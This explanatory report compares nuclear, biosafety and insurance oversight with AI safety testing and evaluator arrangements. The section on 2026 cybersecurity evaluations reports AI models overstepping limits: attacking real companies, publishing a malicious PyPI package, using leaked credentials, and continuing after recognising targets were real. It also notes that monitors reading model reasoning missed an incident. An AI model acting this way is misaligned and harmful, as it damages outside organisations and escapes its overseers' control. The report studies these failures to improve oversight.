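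Supporters' aims for the research include predicting how viruses might evolve, designing vaccines and developing other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. If officials know which changes help a bird virus spread among mammals, for example, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and order vaccine early. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the new policy's categories are so broad that the ban will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training.

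Opponents count a benefit only if safer research could not have produced it and somebody would use the result. A virus may evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, and the same mutation can have different effects in another strain. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic, welcomes the ban in his weekly column *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also approves of making the lead scientist responsible, and of reviewing borderline cases individually because no list could anticipate them all.

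Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied their estimate of the annual chance that a laboratory escape would cause a pandemic by the number of people it might kill. They got an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work. Even at the bottom of that range, the laboratory would have to save about 2,000 lives a year to offset the expected deaths. Fouchier estimated a much lower risk, at which almost any benefit would be enough.

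Supporters have never produced a comparable figure for lives saved, and it is hard to see how they could, since the benefit depends on which pandemics happen and whether governments act on the warning. This is a reason for caution about the few experiments that could start a pandemic, where the possible loss is enormous and the gain is speculative. It is a weaker reason to ban all seven categories, because one of them could include a study of how an ordinary pathogen becomes resistant to a drug, and the benefit of that study to patients may be much clearer.

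### AI tests that reached real companies

AI developers also deliberately create a hazard when they switch off a model's usual filters to test how well it can hack. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that the first search had missed.

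All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. As in OpenAI's test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying to abandon its task and finding no way to do so.
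- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company whose name matched a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Claude then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
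- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model usually kept attacking.

Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic largely retracts this. Its researchers showed Mythos 5 the material it had received during its run, one piece at a time and without context. The model judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

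The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote 88% of the time, up from about 11%, that its target might be real, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up that route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet. This is fairly strong evidence that the false prompt was not the whole explanation. However, the researchers relied on AI graders whose work they could only partly check. METR's independent investigation will have access to the records and staff.

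On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during a wrongly connected exercise, again because an invented target shared its name with a real one. Several developers had hired Irregular, so one faulty setup undermined tests at more than one company.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately connected its exercise to the internet so agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the rest of the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 events outside the test's boundary. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside services and used a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*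 (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in this test.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including sending a false tip to a police site. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

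### What a dangerous test needs

A test often puts a system in conditions where no one has shown it to be safe. Reactor 4 was running at a power level its designers had not analysed, and Claude was running without the filters that protect the public. Evidence about normal operation doesn't cover such a test, so the test needs its own hazard review.

The review has to consider everything the test is connected to. Anthropic admits that an exercise with only fictional targets can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Judging it that way is close to the mistake of calling the Chernobyl test electrical. For an AI test, a reviewer could start by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and checking whether any invented company name belongs to a real company. Both checks take little effort, and together they would probably have exposed the fault that led to the attacks on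 real websites.

The test also needs limits, enforced by something firmer than an instruction. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% when it came three steps earlier, and never without a reminder. A prompt should therefore state the limits, but a network that blocks every address outside the task doesn't depend on the model remembering them.

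People should choose the conditions for aborting a test before it starts, because those running it tend to find reasons to continue. The Chernobyl staff had waited all day, and when the power wouldn't rise to 700 megawatts, they changed the plan to run the test at 200. Researchers saw a similar change in Mythos 5 when they paused its run at different points and asked whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan to publish a package on PyPI, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

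An abort condition should be a simple event that needs no interpretation, such as any traffic to an outside address. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because their input included the model's reasoning, which led them to classify the internet as simulated.

Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the test and enough information to know when to do so. AISI's staff ended their exercise and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing strange data transfers, but that was three days after the evaluation started. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, months after the earliest incident. The American pathogen policy gives the duty to halt to the lead scientist, who is likely to notice trouble first but also has the most to lose by reporting it. Several people should be able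 to stop a test independently, including someone with no stake in the result. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests giving the model a way to stop as well, which would take almost no effort.

### The cost of less realistic tests

AISI had a good reason to connect its test to the internet, since a criminal using the same model would be connected too. If testers disconnect the model, it may do worse than it would for a criminal, and the developer may choose protections that are too weak. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the danger of connected tests, but doesn't offer an answer.

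For tests of what a model can do, the loss is probably modest. Testers can put the usual hacking tools inside the sandbox, along with stored web pages like the ones OpenAI uses in training. They can also connect the model to a few real systems whose owners have agreed to be attacked, and block the rest of the internet. When engineers start up a new reactor, they raise the power in stages and review the results before going higher. An AI tester could similarly begin with the filters on and few connections, then loosen one restriction at a time.

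Tests of how a model chooses to behave lose more information when they are run in a safe simulation. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They may be more careful on the real internet, or they may be as ready as Mythos 5 was to decide that the real internet is a simulation. A safe simulation can't show which is true unless the model doesn't recognise it as one.

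Virologists have the same difficulty with safer substitutes, such as weakened viruses. Critics of gain-of-function research prefer these substitutes, while supporters worry that the results won't hold for the more dangerous viruses they replace.

Avoiding realistic tests altogether is also risky. Reactor 4 ran for more than two years with a backup that nobody had shown would work. Anthropic's suspension is a reasonable response to a year of accidents, but its customers' agents use the live internet every day. If a new model never uses it during testing, it will first do so on release, with its filters on but with far more people giving it instructions.

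## Who should inspect, and who should the inspectors answer to?

When AI tests went wrong in 2026, the companies running them did most of the investigating and decided what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outsiders access, and several proposals in Congress would require outside review. How effective inspectors are depends on what they may see, who pays them, and whether anyone has to act on the problems they find. Nuclear and biological safety regimes have tried several combinations of these arrangements.

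### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC has stationed its own resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Federal rules require the plant to give them free offices and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular employees get. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way. A resident inspector can therefore enter the control room unannounced at any hour, read the log and ask why a pump is out of service.

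An inspector who works among a plant's staff for years may come to see things as they do. The NRC's main remedy is to rotate inspectors, who can usually spend no more than seven years at one site. It also forbids its employees to own shares in reactor companies. Operators pay for most of the NRC's work through fees, but the NRC sets the fees and picks the inspectors, so an operator can't choose a more lenient inspector.

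Only the NRC, not an individual resident, can order a reactor to shut down. It can make the order take effect at once and hear the operator's objections afterwards. Residents raise problems with the operator, who often fixes them the same day, and write up findings. The NRC grades these findings from green to red, mainly by how much the problem raised the risk of core damage, and worse grades bring more inspections.

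In autumn 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, because similar reactors had cracks around the tubes that pass through the lid of the steel vessel. The operator wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The hole had grown while NRC inspectors were at the plant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the company's finances had strongly influenced the decision to delay the shutdown.

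### The industry inspects itself

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj notes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. One company's failure had hurt every operator, so they all had an interest in how the worst-run plant was doing.

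INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. A typical team has around 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators, and stays for two weeks. The team watches how the plant's staff work, for example how one shift hands over to the next, and looks for habits that fall short of the industry's best even if they break no rule. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

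INPO shares its grades with the chief executives of all the companies, but not with the public. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO's president put every company's results on a screen at a yearly meeting of all the chief executives. Companies have money as well as pride at stake, because the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants considers the grades when it sets premiums.

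Peer pressure wasn't always enough without a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then harshly criticised the managers of the company that owned the plant to its board, and the chief executive left within about a year.

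American nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Output rose from under 60% of the maximum to about 90%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but over the same years the NRC tightened its rules and stronger companies bought badly run plants, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) counts INPO-style consortia as key to safety in both nuclear power and aviation, but addresses two of its seven recommendations for AI to national regulators.

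The main complaint about INPO is secrecy. A group founded by Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, spent years trying to make the NRC release INPO's reports on plant events. In 1992 an appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and might stop if they were made public. INPO's defenders say staff speak frankly because the results stay private, which is plausible. But that privacy also means a family living next to a plant with a grade of 4 can't find out its grade. INPO's reviewers also failed to catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse, despite the frankness that privacy is meant to encourage.

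### Committees and inspectors in biology

The biosafety committees that review experiments are part of the institutions they oversee. NIH requires each committee to have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution, and bars members from reviewing their own projects. The other members are usually colleagues of the scientist whose proposal they are reviewing, and may later want that scientist's approval for their own work. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and found that some couldn't show they had ever met. Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to post the minutes online.

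Outside inspectors visit laboratories that hold select agents, and they can stop work there. If CDC or the Department of Agriculture suspends a laboratory's registration, the laboratory may not handle those agents. In July 2019, CDC suspended the registration of the Army's main infectious-disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because the laboratory wasn't reliably decontaminating its waste water. The laboratory didn't resume full operation until the following spring.

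Between visits, inspectors depend on laboratories to report their own mishaps. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a bacterium regulated as a select agent. The law required the university to report the infection, but it didn't do so until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. CDC then stopped all the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. NRC resident inspectors are at nuclear plants every working day, so an operator would find it harder to keep a mishap quiet for a year.

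NIH and CDC also have conflicts of interest. NIH pays for much of the research it oversees, so strict enforcement can delay its own projects and embarrass the officials who chose them. CDC runs high-containment laboratories itself. The Department of Agriculture inspects those, but in 2017 GAO found that the inspection programme was still not structurally separate from some of the laboratories it covered. Nuclear power had the same problem until Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. The NRC took over regulation in 1975.

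### Insurers with money at stake

Nuclear insurers inspect plants too, because they would have to pay for an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies would not build reactors that could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. An operator must now carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, that adds

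95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion.

Once damages reach the liability cap, operators owe only a small surcharge, and Congress has to decide what happens next. In return for the cap, an operator gives up most of its legal defences after a serious accident. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and the operator pays even if a supplier was at fault.

The shared payment gives each owner a financial stake in the safety of other owners' reactors. If every reactor is equally likely to have the accident, the owner of a single reactor would be paying for somebody else's accident 94 times out of 95, and so has good reason to want INPO to be strict with other owners. Critics usually argue that the cap is a hidden subsidy and makes owners less careful than if they faced the whole bill. Compensation after Fukushima has cost several times $15 billion.

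Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would cover "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, whether or not it had been careless, and would have to carry insurance. An uninsured company worth $500 billion could pay for only a tenth of $5 trillion in damage, so its owners have little financial reason to worry about the rest. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter rules. He suggested in a second paper that the government cover losses too big for any insurer by charging developers a fee based on their risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

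Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in compulsory insurance, but the argument about companies that can't pay is sound. The hard part is setting the price. Nuclear insurers in 1957 knew very little about accident rates, so they offered only a small amount of cover. Some insurers now want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle the insurers' pending requests to do so.

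Amodei would keep ordinary liability instead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting companies to be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with no weakening of existing law. Victims of a moderate accident would probably do better under Trout's scheme, because they wouldn't have to show what a careful developer would have done, which nobody has settled yet. The cap would limit compensation for victims of an enormous accident, though they wouldn't recover much from an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company either.

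### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI's closest equivalent to a resident inspector is the "embedded evaluator", which Amodei proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, talk to staff directly, and publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive details but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's aim of checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

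Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors are backed by a regulator that can restrict the bank, while the evaluators are there at the AI company's invitation.

METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. The team is small for this job, given that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banks.

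METR had reviewed Anthropic under an earlier arrangement, which gives some idea of how useful such access is. METR's staff interviewed researchers and saw scores for unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could not have raised this kind of disagreement from public documents.

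The assessment is also hard for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing a roadmap for speeding up would worsen the risk METR was studying. His argument is reasonable, but METR's independence matters more when readers have to trust METR rather than its evidence.

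Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. But the first evaluator named was Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, whereas nonprofits would use their own funding. It also mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

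OpenAI has given outsiders less access. In September Altman promised them "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six worked inside OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly what limited its work. But OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may interview, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the terms it criticises appear in the assessors' own announcements.

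OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Both seem right. The NRC prohibits warning colleagues because people behave differently when they know an inspector is coming, and a list of approved interviewees also gives people considerable warning.

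Brundage and colleagues propose rating such arrangements on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before anyone moves between auditor and company, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work under this plan but could also lose their accreditation.

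### The proposals for a permanent system

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts. At first, developers would volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them to go on sale in the United States.

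Electricity is a better precedent than FINRA. Fortune (2026) overlooks it in describing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to bodies of this kind. For decades, an industry council wrote voluntary reliability standards for the American grid. After the 2003 blackout, Congress let the federal energy regulator make such standards compulsory, with fines. Hassabis's plan could develop in the same way, but Congress acted only after some 50 million people had lost power. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts the voluntary stage would achieve much. Without penalties, he says in TechCentral, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

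The FRONTIER Act relies more on government. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a new under secretary of commerce would license the act's outside verifiers, and that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. Developers would hire them under the framework that led to the bill, and The Decoder reports that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient. An evaluator who saw an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could then block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model might soon cause over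 $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

This is much weaker than a nuclear shutdown order, which takes effect before it can be contested. It is also weaker than what Amodei asked for earlier in the year, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises as a federal agency able to block a release immediately. OpenAI's agents had unrestricted access to the internet for eleven days in July, but a judge would probably not have found a billion-dollar risk on the evidence available in the first week.

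David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, wants an AI version of INPO. In the Los Angeles Times, he separates two jobs that people often treat as one when they talk about regulation: learning about new risks and punishing those who break rules. INPO does the first, which he thinks AI needs more urgently. He considers Amodei's embedded evaluators similar in function but not independent enough. He doesn't mention the NRC's part in making INPO work.

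The table compares these arrangements. A dash marks a point that a proposal or its public summaries leave open.

| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Power to stop | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC residents | Like an employee's | Operators, through set fees | The NRC can order a shutdown | Most safety reports |
| INPO | Two-week visits | Member companies | None | None |
| Biosafety committees | Proposals and laboratories | The institution | Can refuse a project | Minutes |
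| Select agent inspectors | Registered laboratories | Government | Can suspend registration | Mostly totals |
| Nuclear insurers | Set by contract | Operators, through premiums | Can withdraw cover | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Like a risk team's, with exceptions | METR's donors | None | Yes, after redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Varies, approved staff only | – | None | Yes, after redactions |
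| Hassabis's standards body | Models before release | Mostly AI companies | Later, by failing a model | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Company practices | – | Commerce secretary | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular reviews | Developers | A judge, if Commerce asks | Developers' own reports |
| Victor's AI institute | Peer review | AI companies | None | – |

### Does one AI company's accident ruin the others?

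An AI version of INPO would need companies to believe that they share one reputation. Events in 2026 give mixed evidence that they do. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into AI companies across the industry, so one firm's trouble does spread. But according to TechCentral, the Commerce Department put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls in June, after Amazon researchers got around a protection on Fable 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off worldwide for two weeks. Rivals' less capable models stayed on sale, even though Anthropic demonstrated that they could do the same things.

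The difference from 1979 is mostly about customers. An electricity company then had a local monopoly, so it gained nothing when another company's reactor melted. An AI customer can change supplier in an afternoon. Suppose an accident costs each rival an amount *s* in lost trust and new rules, and brings it *g* in customers who switch. A rival then has a selfish reason to prevent the accident only if

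*s* > *g*

Nuclear operators gained almost nothing from a rival's accident. AI companies could gain a lot from a rival's moderate accident, and the damage to the whole industry would outweigh that gain only if the accident was bad enough to frighten everybody. Peer pressure would therefore be weakest against the moderate failures it is supposed to catch early. INPO has survived even though many American reactors have sold power in competitive markets since about 2000, but this is limited evidence for AI because those plants all sell the same electricity, and customers aren't paying for a better way of maintaining pumps.

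In AI, knowledge about safety overlaps with knowledge about how to build a better model, which makes trade secrets a bigger obstacle. INPO borrows its reviewers from other operators. Victor accepts that AI companies won't lend their best people to inspect rivals, and suggests instead hiring engineers who care about the problem and paying them well. That solves the staffing problem, but INPO's pressure came from chief executives seeing one another's grades, so AI companies would have to let their rivals see something. They could probably accept sharing a grade from 1 to 5, since it reveals very little about how a model works.

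Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion. AI companies should face little legal risk in comparing notes on how to contain an agent. Agreeing on how fast to train new models is riskier, and Amodei wants a government waiver for it. A federally supervised body might have some protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions, normally a plain breach of antitrust law, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, so it would need Congress to write similar federal supervision into law.

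Critics of both plans suspect a cartel. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Amodei answers in Fortune (2026) that this depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to design proposals that burden the leading companies. The framework behind its bill fits that description, since it covers developers of very large models only if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Bhardwaj grants that industry self-regulation can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and says it works only within a system of public authority and verification.

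Developers who publish their models' weights are the hardest to bring under inspection. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and none could easily leave, because its insurer and the NRC would want to know why. A Chinese company that releases its model for anyone to download needs neither American insurance nor an American licence, and an accident with that model could still damage the companies that had submitted to review. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model, open or closed, wherever it came from, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how to make Chinese developers take part. Victor would start with the few big companies working in the United States and expand later, as nuclear operators did when they founded a worldwide association after Chernobyl. That order is reasonable, but published weights, unlike reactors, can be copied while the association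 is still recruiting members.

### Who gets the bad news

In June, the American government switched off two leading AI models within days of their release. This suggests it can still intervene credibly in AI, though Victor thinks it has lost that ability. But the government had neither an inspector's report to act on nor a procedure for acting. The evaluators now inside the companies do produce reports, but no one is obliged to act on them.

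Both bills give the job to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. That would recreate the conflict between promoting and regulating an industry that Congress removed from nuclear power when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The federal examiners in the November 2026 framework would be closer to the NRC's resident inspectors, but they too would need an agency willing to report bad news about a successful American industry.

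Payment is easier to fix. Developers can cover the cost, as reactor operators do, provided that someone else sets the fee and assigns the evaluator. Anthropic's framework already includes this kind of assignment. Sending the evaluator's unredacted report to a regulator cleared to read it would take only a modest change. METR's six people could then tell the regulator what had been redacted, and the regulator could call Anthropic the same evening.

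## How do industries learn from accidents and near misses?

A regulator can be told about an accident promptly and still do little with the information. On 25 September 1977, the superintendent of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, telephoned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about an accident the day before. The NRC's notice of the call lists a cracked ventilation duct and some damaged insulation, with no injuries or release of radioactivity. The NRC sent an inspector, but eighteen months later an accident that began in almost the same way wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

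### The valve that stuck open

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. Each kept its coolant circuit at the right pressure with a pressuriser, a tank connected to the circuit and partly filled with steam. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

At Davis-Besse, a false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The coolant heated up and expanded. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The coolant pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, and the coolant began to boil.

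The operators judged how much water was in the circuit from the level in the pressuriser. But steam forming elsewhere pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge read full while the circuit was losing water. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. After about 25 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only about 9% power, so the fuel was giving off little heat.

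Three Mile Island's second reactor was near full power at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding its steam generators stopped. The relief valve opened and stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The pressuriser gauge read full, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been a minor one. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977 when operators there also cut back the emergency pumps, defends the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

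Several people saw the danger before the accident at Three Mile Island. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned that operators needed clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency pumps on. Colleagues in another department worried that this might overfill the cooling circuit. Managers never settled the question, and the company sent its customers no new instructions until after the accident. It also hadn't told them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it designed. At the NRC, an inspector named James Creswell pursued his worries about the Davis-Besse plant until two commissioners met him, six days before the accident.

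Operators had been sending the NRC written reports of unusual events for years before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. NRC (1980) mentions a review of the reports from 1976 to 1978, which the regulator's advisers didn't finish until September 1979, six months after the accident. The regulator had the information, but it was nobody's main job to work out what a report from one plant meant for the others.

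### Deadlines, precursors and a seven-level scale

After the accident, the NRC tightened its reporting deadlines. Under the rules in force for most of this century, an operator must telephone the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of lesser events, such as an unplanned shutdown. The operator must also submit a written report within 60 days that explains the cause, what will change at the plant, and whether something similar has happened there before.

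The NRC also set up an office in 1979 to analyse reports from all plants together. INPO, the industry's own inspection body, began sorting the reports and sending the important ones to every operator. Analysing and sharing reports was probably a bigger change than the new reporting rules, because the NRC had learned of the Davis-Besse accident within a day under the old ones.

Analysts then needed a way to pick out the reports that mattered. They look for "precursors", events after which the probability of core damage was at least one in a million, given what had already failed. Suppose a relief valve sticks open, the emergency pumps fail one time in 1,000, and operators wrongly switch them off one time in 50. The probability of core damage is then about

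0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021

or roughly one in 48. If this happens nine times and nobody changes anything, the probability of at least one damaged core is

1 − (1 − 0.021)⁹ ≈ 17%.

The inputs are invented, but the method shows why an event that only cracked a duct could deserve more attention than one that injured somebody.

The International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, is mainly for telling the public how severe an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is rated level 5, an "Accident with Wider Consequences", according to Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident*. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if it removes most of a plant's protections, as a fire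 at the Spanish plant Vandellòs did in 1989.

Governments rate the accidents in their own countries, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima 4 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, then 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the tsunami. Other operators also can't learn from a rating what they need to fix, so ratings can't replace the written reports.

### Infections that nobody has to report

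American laboratories must tell the government immediately if they lose a select agent or release one outside its primary barriers. NIH also requires the institutions it funds to report accidents with recombinant material. No federal biosafety rule covers a worker who catches an unlisted, unmodified organism in a privately funded laboratory. Few countries require reports of laboratory accidents at all, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

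Researchers can count only the laboratory accidents that somebody chose to publish. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), a review in The Lancet Microbe, found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. Anthrax, SARS and polio each escaped three times. Half the infections were with a common bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and a single American outbreak in teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of them. Procedural errors, such as choosing the wrong protective equipment or washing hands badly, caused 69% of all the infections. Only three infections involved organisms in risk group 4.

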